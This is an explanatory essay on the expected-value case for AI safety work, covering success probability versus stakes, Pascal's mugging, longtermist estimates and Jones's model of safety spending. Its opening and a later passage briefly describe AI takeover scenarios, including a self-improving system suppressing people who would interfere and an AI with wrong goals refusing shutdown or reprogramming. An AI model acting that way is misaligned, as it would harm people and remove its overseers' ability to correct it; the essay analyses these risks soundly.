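# Does the expected value of shaping advanced AI depend mainly on its probability of success?

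## What the probability of success means in an expected-value estimate

Strong AI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. A system that far exceeds that ability is a superintelligence. Nobody knows what would happen if such systems arrived, and some possible results would be very hard to reverse. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, describes two. In a takeover, an AI system that can improve its own design becomes superintelligent, gathers resources for its aims, and kills or permanently suppresses the people who might interfere. In an entrenchment, an authoritarian state reaches superintelligence first, uses it to dominate the world, and hands power to a system that keeps the ruler's ideology in place indefinitely.

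A shaping effort is any attempt to improve the long-run results of advanced AI by changing how people develop or use it. Greaves and MacAskill divide this work into technical safety research and policy. A research team might look for a way to check, before release, whether a system pursues the goal its developers intended. A policy group might press governments to agree to ban the use of any system that fails such a check. Both kinds of work take money and careers that could go to something else, such as providing bed nets against malaria, so people ask whether the effort is worth more than the alternative.

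### From two outcomes to one product

The usual tool for that comparison is expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is worth 5 units in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Since 4 is less than 5, the walker should take the umbrella.

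A shaping effort fits the same scheme. Suppose that the arrival of strong AI ends in one of two ways, a better outcome with value G or a worse one with value B. Let q₁ be the probability of the better outcome if someone makes the effort, and q₀ its probability if nobody does. Then:

- expected value with the effort = q₁G + (1 − q₁)B
- expected value without the effort = q₀G + (1 − q₀)B

Subtract the lower line from the upper one and most of the terms cancel, which leaves (q₁ − q₀) × (G − B). The first bracket is the success probability, p. The second is the stakes, V. Hence

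**EV = p × V, where p = Pr(good outcome with the effort) − Pr(good outcome without it).**

If an effort raises the chance of the better outcome from 70% to 70.1%, p is the increase, or one in a thousand. If V is the lives of everyone now alive, roughly 8 billion people, the effort is worth about 8 million lives in expectation, before subtracting its cost.

The formula assumes only two possible outcomes, but the future could turn out in many more ways, and an effort could also make a bad outcome less bad without preventing it. In that case the full sum over outcomes applies, and no single p captures the effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, though one can also use objective chances or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Strong AI will arrive at most once, either with a given effort or without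 it, so no one will observe both q₁ and q₀, the two quantities whose difference is p. This difference can be negative, since an effort may do harm.

### Baseline risk is a different number

Discussions of AI risk mostly revolve around another probability, the baseline risk: the chance of the bad outcome if nobody makes the effort in question. People in the field call it p(doom). (An ordinary estimate of p(doom) usually allows for the safety work that the speaker expects others to do, so it is a baseline for one further effort, not for the field as a whole.) In the notation above it is 1 − q₀. If an effort removes some share of the baseline risk, then

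p = baseline risk × share of the risk removed.

Therefore p can never be larger than the baseline risk, but it can be smaller by any amount. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic over the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%. Multiplying the two gives the spending a success probability of about 1 in 2.2 million.

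People mix up the two numbers most often in arguments about Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, named the problem in *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in *Pascal’s mugging* (2009). In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will deliver is 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he calculates an expected gain of nearly 100 happy days and hands over the wallet. Almost everyone feels that he should not have, although philosophers disagree about why.

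In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan rejects the charge, sometimes made by critics of AI safety work, that its supporters are swayed by enormous stakes and a negligible chance, as in Pascal's wager. Brennan had asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is within ten years, and they answered 10%, 20%, 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them answered one in a sextillion and then appealed to the size of the future. Brennan is far less worried and, when pressed, puts the chance at perhaps 1%. Even 1% is an everyday number, roughly the share of people who have red hair. People routinely plan around one-in-ten dangers.

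In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) replies to this style of argument with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a bajillion, but he points out that the flip will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You object that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, and he answers that it cannot be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

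That answer should persuade nobody. The baseline risk is one half, but handing over the wallet would remove only one in a bajillion of that risk, so p is half of one in a bajillion. The offer would be about as suspect if the risk of hell were 5% or 95%. Multiplying p by ten bajillion people still gives an expected five people saved for one wallet, which is why the offer is a mugging. Thornley concludes that a high p(doom) does not rebut the charge of mugging. A rebuttal has to show that the chance of making a difference is high enough, and he believes that for AI it is, even for one person.

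Brennan's figures are all baseline risks, and a reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* raised the same difficulty, that the danger may be large while a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small. But Brennan's essay ends by calling on governments to heavily regulate any technology that might cause human extinction, and to ban the deployment of advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. This fits a reader's reply to Thornley that people who cite a high p(doom) are often arguing about what society or the United States should do, and assume that large institutions could greatly reduce the risk if they tried.

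For that question, the inference from a high baseline risk to a high p is much stronger, because a government can license, inspect and forbid. If the baseline risk is 10% and determined state action would remove a tenth of it, p is 1 in 100, which is too high for a Pascal's mugging. The inference still needs the premise that state action would work, which the reader who made the reply believed but didn't consider certain. For an individual choosing a career, the premise must be that one more person would noticeably change the odds, and a high p(doom) gives almost no support to that. So Brennan's argument supports the regulation Brennan wants reasonably well, but it is an incomplete answer to someone who fears wasting their career.

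A figure for p is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose effort it describes. If ten thousand people together have a 1 in 100 chance of averting a catastrophe, each person's share averages one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* illustrates the problem with judging such shares one at a time. By its rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking both ways carries a risk of injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who ignored every risk of that size would never look, and would run a far higher risk over a lifetime of crossings. If everyone in a country did the same, many more pedestrians would die.

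Tiny probabilities can also enter the estimate through V, the value of the better outcome if it comes about. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argued that critics who invoke Pascal against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions, mean the probability that the future will contain septillions of people, not the probability of extinction. The commenter added that a high risk of extinction strengthens their objection by making that future less likely. The first point is right, because V is an average over longer and shorter futures, and a remote chance of a gigantic one can supply most of it. Whether extinction risk lowers V depends on when the danger falls. A danger that returns every century lowers V because it shortens the future that the effort would save, while one confined to the next few decades makes the better outcome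 harder to reach but no less valuable.

### Three senses of "dominated by p"

The claim that p dominates an expected-value estimate can mean several things. One trivial meaning is that doubling p doubles the estimate. Because the estimate is a product, doubling V also doubles it, so proportionality gives no reason to single out either factor.

A more useful claim concerns the decision. For every effort there is a break-even probability, the value of p at which the effort is worth exactly as much as the best alternative use of the same resources:

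break-even p = value of the best alternative ÷ V.

A better estimate of p can change the decision only if the plausible values of p lie on both sides of the break-even probability. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100, or one life per $4,000, so $1 billion of nets would save 250,000 people. If a shaping effort cost the same and the stakes were the 8 billion people now alive, the break-even probability would be 1 in 32,000. Someone who thinks that p could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand cannot tell whether to fund that effort, so a better estimate of p would be useful. If the stakes were ten thousand times larger, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 320 million, which is below the whole range. The decision would then depend on whether V is really that large.

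The umbrella example shows the same thing on a small scale. With the values given earlier, the walker should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then changes the values but keeps their order, assigning 4 to carrying the umbrella, 2 to getting wet, and 8 to walking dry and unencumbered. This raises the break-even chance of rain to two thirds, so at a 60% chance of rain the walker should now leave the umbrella behind instead of carrying it.

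In the remaining sense, the estimate depends mainly on whichever factor accounts for most of its spread. If p still ranges from one in a million to one in a thousand, and V ranges from 8 billion to 80 billion lives, the estimate runs from 8,000 lives to 80 million. Of that ten-thousandfold spread, p contributes a factor of a thousand and V a factor of ten, so p dominates. But p may not dominate if V includes every generation that might ever live, because guesses about V can then differ by far more than a thousandfold. If p might be negative, comparing factors this way no longer works, because the estimate could be above or below zero.

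A factor can account for nearly all the spread in an estimate without affecting the decision. Suppose the shaping effort in the example cost $20 million instead of $1 billion, with the same range for p. Spending that money on bed nets would save 5,000 people, which is fewer than even the lowest estimate for the shaping effort, whose range runs from 8,000 to 80 million. The thousandfold uncertainty about p would therefore not change the choice. Conversely, even a narrow range for p can matter to the decision if it includes values on both sides of the break-even point. The two questions open to dispute are whether p settles the decision and whether it accounts for most of the uncertainty.

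Views fall roughly into five groups. Some people hold that the future is so large that even a minute p justifies the effort, so V is the factor that matters. Others think p is high enough to justify the effort on ordinary stakes, such as the lives of people now alive, without counting distant generations. Sceptics hold that p is negligible, or that nobody has the evidence to support any figure for it. A fourth group focuses on persistence, because even a successful effort is worth little in the long run if later events soon cancel its effect. The fifth group questions whether p is positive before asking how large it is, because work meant to make advanced AI safer might instead speed up its arrival or put it in worse hands.

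## The view that the size of the future settles the question

People who hold this view can grant that any one effort to shape advanced AI will probably achieve nothing, because they think the number of future lives at stake makes up for a tiny chance of success. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) introduces the idea with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, since the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years and only extinction would deprive humanity of all that time.

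If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length are possible. Bostrom then supposes that someone lowers the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential, by one millionth of one percentage point. That makes p one in a hundred million, and the expected gain is 100 million lives.

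This figure leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both raises Bostrom's lower bound to 10⁵² lives. Even if this bound has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs actually multiply to 10³⁰, but the discrepancy doesn't affect his conclusion, because 10²⁰ lives already exceeds any ordinary good. He concludes that altruists should generally try to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls maxipok.

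Bostrom's reductions in risk are illustrations, not estimates of what a project would achieve. Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, offers some reason to think that people can achieve reductions large enough to be useful. Beckstead gives humanity and its descendants at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, because he thinks a lower figure would require more certainty about the future than anyone has. If they do last that long, he gives them at least a 1% chance of settling other star systems and surviving for 100 trillion years, until the longest-lived stars burn out. Multiplying the two chances by 100 trillion years gives 10 billion expected years of civilisation.

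Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million is then worth 10,000 expected years. Beckstead compares this with an imagined worldwide success that makes the present century go twice as well, which adds the equivalent of one extra century. The small reduction in risk is worth 100 times more. He thinks humanity could collectively achieve such a reduction, because it has already tracked most large asteroids near the Earth, cut its nuclear arsenals and set up disease surveillance, and could do all of these better. But he thinks a single project will most likely have very little effect on civilisation's prospects, and he does not claim great confidence in his thesis.

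Nearly all of Beckstead's 10 billion years come from the one-in-ten-thousand chance of settling the stars. The 1% chance of a billion years on Earth contributes only 10 million. Without the chance of settling the stars, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would be worth ten years, a tenth as much as doubling the value of the present century. So the comparison depends on the remote possibility of settling the stars as well as on p.

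### Three estimates of the number of future lives

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill address that dependence by running the argument on three sizes of future. (The figures here are from the 2021 working paper, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.) They begin with scenarios for how far civilisation spreads. If it stays on Earth for a million years, roughly as long as a mammal species might last, with 10 billion lives per century, the future holds 10¹⁴ lives. A biological civilisation would have 10²⁷ lives if it filled the solar system and 10³⁶ if it filled the Milky Way. A galaxy filled with conscious digital minds would have 10⁴⁵.

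The scenarios differ so much in size that the largest one with any appreciable credence (degree of belief) accounts for almost all of the average. A credence of 0.01% in the biological Milky Way scenario adds 10³² lives to the average. The remaining 99.99%, if placed on the Earthbound future, adds about 10¹⁴, a billionth of a billionth as much.

Pessimism about survival does little to reduce the expected number of future people. A 50% chance that there will be none only halves it. But suppose someone expects 10 billion lives per century for a million years, and then moves 1% of their credence to a future with a trillion lives per century for 100 million years. The expected number rises a hundredfold.

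Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ lives, and they believe that no reasonable estimate could be lower. A one-in-a-trillion credence in a biological civilisation across the Milky Way would be enough to reach it. They recognise that some readers will object to an argument that depends on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they add two smaller estimates. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in a biological civilisation across the solar system, with no credence in digital minds or wider settlement. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, counts only the million-year future on Earth. Thornley also reaches 10¹⁴ in *Summary*, a digest of the paper, but starts from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with 10 billion lives per century.

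In defence of the larger numbers, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether you would be as surprised to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems as you would be to win the lottery. This is a fair challenge to anyone whose credence in such a spread is zero, because science has found no obstacle to space settlement. It doesn't establish any particular credence, but the low estimate requires only one in a billion. The restricted estimate is therefore a deliberately harsh test, and the value of p matters most under it.

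### The calculation for AI

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying these gives p:

**p = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion.**

They treat the effect as proportional to the money, so $100 buys a ten-millionth of that, or one in a trillion. Spending $100 therefore does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted estimate, compared with 0.025 for bed nets.

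The first assumption has much more support than the second. In surveys, the median estimate of the risk was 5% both among 352 AI researchers and among participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Greaves and MacAskill put expert opinion at 1–10% and then take a tenth of the lower end. They cite nothing for the share of the risk that $1 billion would remove, and they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Since p is the product of the two, it is no better supported than the second.

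Greaves and MacAskill's argument for funding AI work also relies on how little money the field had at the time. The Open Philanthropy Project, the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, was spending under $30 million a year on them, so $1 billion would have covered more than thirty years of that spending. They say they are unsure whether their conclusion would still hold if a tenth of the world's economic output already went to the best long-term work. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more far-reaching one, and they do not reach a firm view on which is more plausible.

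Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for two other dangers, pandemics and asteroids. The table gives the expected lives, or their equivalent in value, per $100 spent.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
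| Detection of the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

All three long-term efforts beat bed nets on the main and low estimates, but only AI work does so on the restricted estimate, which assumes the smallest future. Its advantage comes entirely from p, which is about 5,500 times higher per dollar than for pandemics. Yet AI work also has the least evidence for its p. The asteroid figure, by comparison, draws on impact records and the cost of a real sky survey, although it also includes guesses about deflection and how many people would survive.

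### How low the bar is

Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply a break-even probability, which is the 250,000 lives that $1 billion of nets would save divided by the number of lives at stake. The next table gives this probability for their three estimates of that number and for the 8 billion people now alive. The last column divides their p of 1 in 100,000 by the break-even probability. Neither column of results appears in their paper.

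| Lives at stake | Break-even p for $1 billion | Their p as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 40 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 40 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4,000 |
| 8 billion | about 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about one third |

If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, Greaves and MacAskill could have overstated p by a factor of a billion and AI work would still win easily. Arguing about whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10% would be pointless, provided that p is positive at all. (If the effort does more harm than good, the same huge stakes make the harm huge too.)

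If only people now alive count, the same p gives the effort an expected 80,000 lives saved, about a third of the 250,000 that nets save. This result depends heavily on the inputs. Changing only the cautious 0.1% to the surveys' median of 5% raises the effort's expected total to 4 million lives, sixteen times as many as nets save. The value of p determines the decision when the stakes are ordinary but hardly affects it when they are astronomical.

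A reader of Thornley's digest doubted that anyone working to reduce the risk of catastrophe believes $1 billion would lower it by only 1 in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill offer that figure as a lower bound, not as the most likely value, and a lower bound is enough for their argument because of how large they expect the future to be.

### Where the argument fails

Greaves and MacAskill give inputs for which bed nets do more good than AI spending. If only 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk, then p is one in ten billion. In that case, $100 of AI spending does as much good as saving 0.001 lives, a twenty-fifth of what $100 spent on nets achieves.

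This result requires all three pessimistic inputs. With the usual 1% reduction in place of 0.001%, the figure is one life per $100, 40 times as good as nets. With the usual 0.1% risk but the tiny reduction, it is 0.1 lives per $100, still four times as good as nets. If both probabilities stay tiny but the future holds 10¹⁸ lives, it is ten lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill call the combination of all three inputs unreasonable. They concede that no watertight argument rules it out, but they think a set of beliefs can be unreasonable even if no one can refute it. They also acknowledge the matter is contentious and ask for more research on the numbers.

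Their judgement is more convincing for some of the inputs than for others. A risk of 0.001% is 5,000 times lower than the median in the surveys, and limiting the future to 10¹⁴ lives rules out space settlement altogether. There is no comparable objection to assuming that safety spending removes a very small share of the risk, because nobody has measured what it achieves. But a sceptic who accepts the 0.1% risk and the restricted future would have to believe that $1 billion removes less than 1/400,000 of that risk. They might think, for instance, that the work has no bearing on the systems that will eventually matter. They would need an argument for this, since general uncertainty about the effect of research does not favour so small a number over a larger one.

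Greaves and MacAskill also answer people who think that no present project can work. They say society could fund research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. Anyone who rejects their conclusion because the far future is too hard to influence must therefore think that every available option has a negligible effect, and be nearly certain that no better one will turn up. That is a demanding position, but the research option helps only if later governments and donors act on the findings.

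### What could bring the stakes down

A critic can also accept p but dispute V. If p is 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, nets have the higher expected value only if the value at stake is less than that of 25 billion lives, about three times the number of people now alive. Some views about value put the value at stake below that threshold.

One is pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless future of constant size counts for as much as 100 years at full value. With 10 billion lives per century, V is then about 10 billion lives, and nets have the higher expected value. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument, but they reject any such rate, as do almost all moral philosophers. Economists are more evenly divided. In one survey of specialists in discounting, 38% endorsed a rate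 of zero.

Beckstead borrows an example from Parfit to explain what is wrong with discounting. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later, suffering the same injury in either case. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse, though it is hard to see why the date should matter so much.

Another way to shrink V is to deny that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives and nature has recovered. The paper's stated intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. If that is right, value has a ceiling, and multiplying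 p by 10²⁴ lives overstates the stakes.

Beckstead tells a story to argue against the view that each additional good life adds less value than the one before. World leaders decide that a system for deflecting asteroids is worth its cost, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people in an unreachable region of space planted life on Earth, and that enormous numbers of them had wonderful lives. On the diminishing-value view, the leaders should now think the system less important, which Beckstead finds absurd. A defender of the ceiling could reply that only lives people can still affect should count towards it, so the story isn't decisive. But a ceiling favours bed nets in this comparison only if it is very low. The two options are equal at 25 billion lives, and the utopia alone has four times that many people at any moment.

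Another objection comes from population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the absence of future people is not itself a loss. Extinction then harms mainly the people alive when it happens, and the stakes no longer grow with the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover need not leave the future empty. A system that seized power might create a vast population in pursuit of its goals, and AI safety work could change how well those beings live. V then remains large, but the population might consist almost entirely of AIs, so the reply depends on whether AIs can have lives that matter morally.

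Even with astronomical stakes, the change in the probability of catastrophe may leave out much of an effort's value. Beckstead objected to maxipok on this ground in 2013, pointing out that a lasting improvement in values or institutions could make the whole future a thousandth better without preventing any catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the objection into a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with subscript x for the effort and b for the baseline without it. Counting the value of a catastrophe as zero,

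**gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).**

The first term is p × V as before. The second is the improvement in the survivors' future, which is negligible if nearly every possible future is either nearly worthless or close to a single very high value. Bostrom has suggested that good enough civilisations might all approach the best course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that a permanent dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care about it.

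The second term can also reverse a decision. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the whole future 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, creating it is the better choice, because p is positive. But the expected value of the future would fall from 99% of its full amount to 95%.

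## The view that success is likely enough for ordinary stakes to justify the effort

Even if only the people now alive count, a small effort can be worthwhile without a high probability of success. A $1 million donation to bed nets saves about 250 lives. An AI effort that costs the same matches this in expectation if it has a 1 in 32 million chance of saving all 8 billion people. Some people think the chance is far higher for a well-chosen effort, because few people work on the problem, the important decisions are still open, early work influences later work, and many people are only a few steps removed from those who will decide.

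### A calculation from 2015

Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, set out a case of this kind in 2015. He wanted critics to stop dismissing AI safety research as a Pascal's mugging. Most people in the field, he wrote, thought that their chance of affecting the outcome was low but real, like a voter's chance of changing an election result. As an example he listed what such a person might believe:

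- There is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable people who start now and continue for their whole careers raise the odds of solving it by 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

**0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03% for the team of five and 0.006% for each member.**

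Each member's share is about 1 in 17,000. If success saved everyone now alive, that would be 480,000 lives in expectation, nearly 2,000 times as many as $1 million of nets. But Wiblin's end point is only an AI whose goals fit human values significantly better, and without the team's work the AI might not have killed everyone anyway. If there was a one in ten chance that it would have, the figure falls to 48,000 lives, still far more than the nets save.

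Wiblin accepted that the numbers might be far too optimistic and invited critics to argue about them. He also said the problem might need no solution, have an easy one, be almost impossible to solve, or be a close call that depends on how hard people work and when they start. Extra effort makes a large difference only in a close call, so anyone who thinks a close call unlikely should use a number below 1%. Wiblin replied that nobody had yet done enough work to know which of these was true, and that this ignorance was a poor reason to assume that work is useless.

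Two of his inputs have since changed. He checked the 1% by noting that five people would add 20% to the effort at the time, which implies a field of about 25 people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, and one reader thought even that was probably far too low. Five more people would now add less than 0.5%. If their effect shrinks in the same proportion, the 1% becomes about 0.02%, and each member's chance falls from 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 730,000.

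The chance of superintelligence, however, now looks higher. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026) collects forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. The dates run from 2027 to 2047, and the median on the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026 was 2032. Such an AI need not be a superintelligence, but someone who accepts these dates would be unlikely to keep Wiblin's 10% for a whole century. Raising it to 50% gives each team member about a 1 in 150,000 chance of success, or some 54,000 lives saved in expectation if success saves everyone. The growth of the field has greatly reduced the estimate, but it is still about 200 times the break-even point for $1 million. The least certain input is the 30%, which was a guess in 2015 and still is. It could fall if there is less time, or rise if researchers have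 better systems to experiment on.

### Neglect, timing and access

The argument from neglect is that the first people to work on a problem can pick the most promising projects, while later arrivals choose from what is left and their work overlaps with other people's. Shulman and Thornley illustrate the overlap in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research practices would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Whichever measure a government adopts first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

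The field's research fellowships expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Many reportedly accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, so a typical applicant who wins a place may only displace someone almost as good.

Funding had also grown. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. In February 2026, one British fund had £27 million to give and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that one nonprofit, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of philanthropic money, about $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in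 AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic, one of the big AI companies, has since listed. Chen also suspects that the field's largest donors hold much of their wealth in AI, in which case a crash in the industry would also reduce safety funding.

The AI safety field is still tiny compared with the AI industry. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Neglect is therefore still a fair reason for society to spend more and for someone with a rare skill to join, but it is a much weaker reason for the average newcomer to join than it was when 25 people worked on the problem.

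Timing matters because early researchers train the people who later lead teams, and early rules take effect before companies have built their business around being unregulated. Growiec and Prettner add that the work should be finished before transformative AI takes over, because an AI with the wrong goals would not let people switch it off or reprogram it. They describe existing regulation as late and mostly concerned with privacy and intellectual property, so most rules on existential risk have yet to be written.

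The value of an early start depends on the date. In 2015 a student could train for ten years and still be early. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, someone who begins a doctorate in 2026 will finish perhaps a year before then. Forecasts like this favour work with quick results over long training. They also weaken the case for waiting and working on the problem later, an alternative Wiblin had taken seriously.

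The argument from access also works by multiplying probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading a legislator's adviser, the adviser has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the legislator, and the legislator has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a law passed. The analyst then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the law. If the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, the analyst's p is one in a million, which is worth an expected 8,000 lives on ordinary stakes.

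Growiec and Prettner expect only a few people, such as political leaders and the heads of the leading AI companies, to decide whether to deploy transformative AI. Few people would therefore need to be persuaded, but they may be hard to persuade. Growiec and Prettner write that these people's careers suggest they are unusually willing to run existential risks, and that competition may make them feel they have no choice. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, described the same competitive pressure in an interview with Gilson (2026). Each AI company reasons that its rivals will race whatever it does, and that it may be the safest of them, so it races too. Persuading one chief executive may therefore achieve little unless the others follow.

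The field's growth has given outsiders more contact with the companies. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the British fund, for example, and Redwood investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents. But more people now compete for the attention of the same officials and executives.

### Jones's model of what society should spend

A government setting a budget doesn't need to know how much one more person would add. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

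How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's model, society passes through a dangerous period of T years, and at the end of it AI either kills everyone or does not. During the period people divide their income between consumption and safety. Let z be total safety spending, measured in years of GDP. An equivalent way of writing his risk function is

**risk = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)ᶻ**

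Here δ₀ is the risk without any safety spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The table gives the baseline values and the ranges that Jones randomly samples in his simulations.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
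| Share that can be removed (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Effectiveness of a year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million, or 180 years of consumption | $5–15 million |

With the baseline values, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Society should keep spending until the lives it expects to save with the last dollar are worth only as much as the consumption it gives up. Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only 20% of the risk.

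Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65.1% of the runs, and in 33.1% the best amount was zero. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting one future population as large as the present one raises the average to 18.4%, and allowing an initial risk of up to 10% raises it to 20.7%. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones told Gilson that the right amount is far more than is now spent.

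The runs that recommend spending nothing have a simple explanation. Let WTP, for willingness to pay, be the expected value of the lives at risk from the removable part of the danger, in years of GDP per person. By the end of the ten years a 40-year-old has fewer years left to lose, so after discounting Jones values the remaining life at about 120 years of consumption instead of 180. WTP is then 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The best amount to spend is zero if

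**ξ × T × WTP < 1.**

At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that dividing any one of the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness by five reduces the best investment to zero, since the left side falls to 0.6. These three inputs determine p. A factor of five is a small error for quantities nobody has measured, but here it lowers the best investment from a sixth of national income to zero.

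The result may be even more fragile than that, because the baseline answer is inconsistent with the value of life Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It reduces each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. This happens because the model measures the value of a life against one year's consumption, while people give up consumption in all ten. Counting the cost in every year removes the factor T from the condition. The left side then drops from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero.

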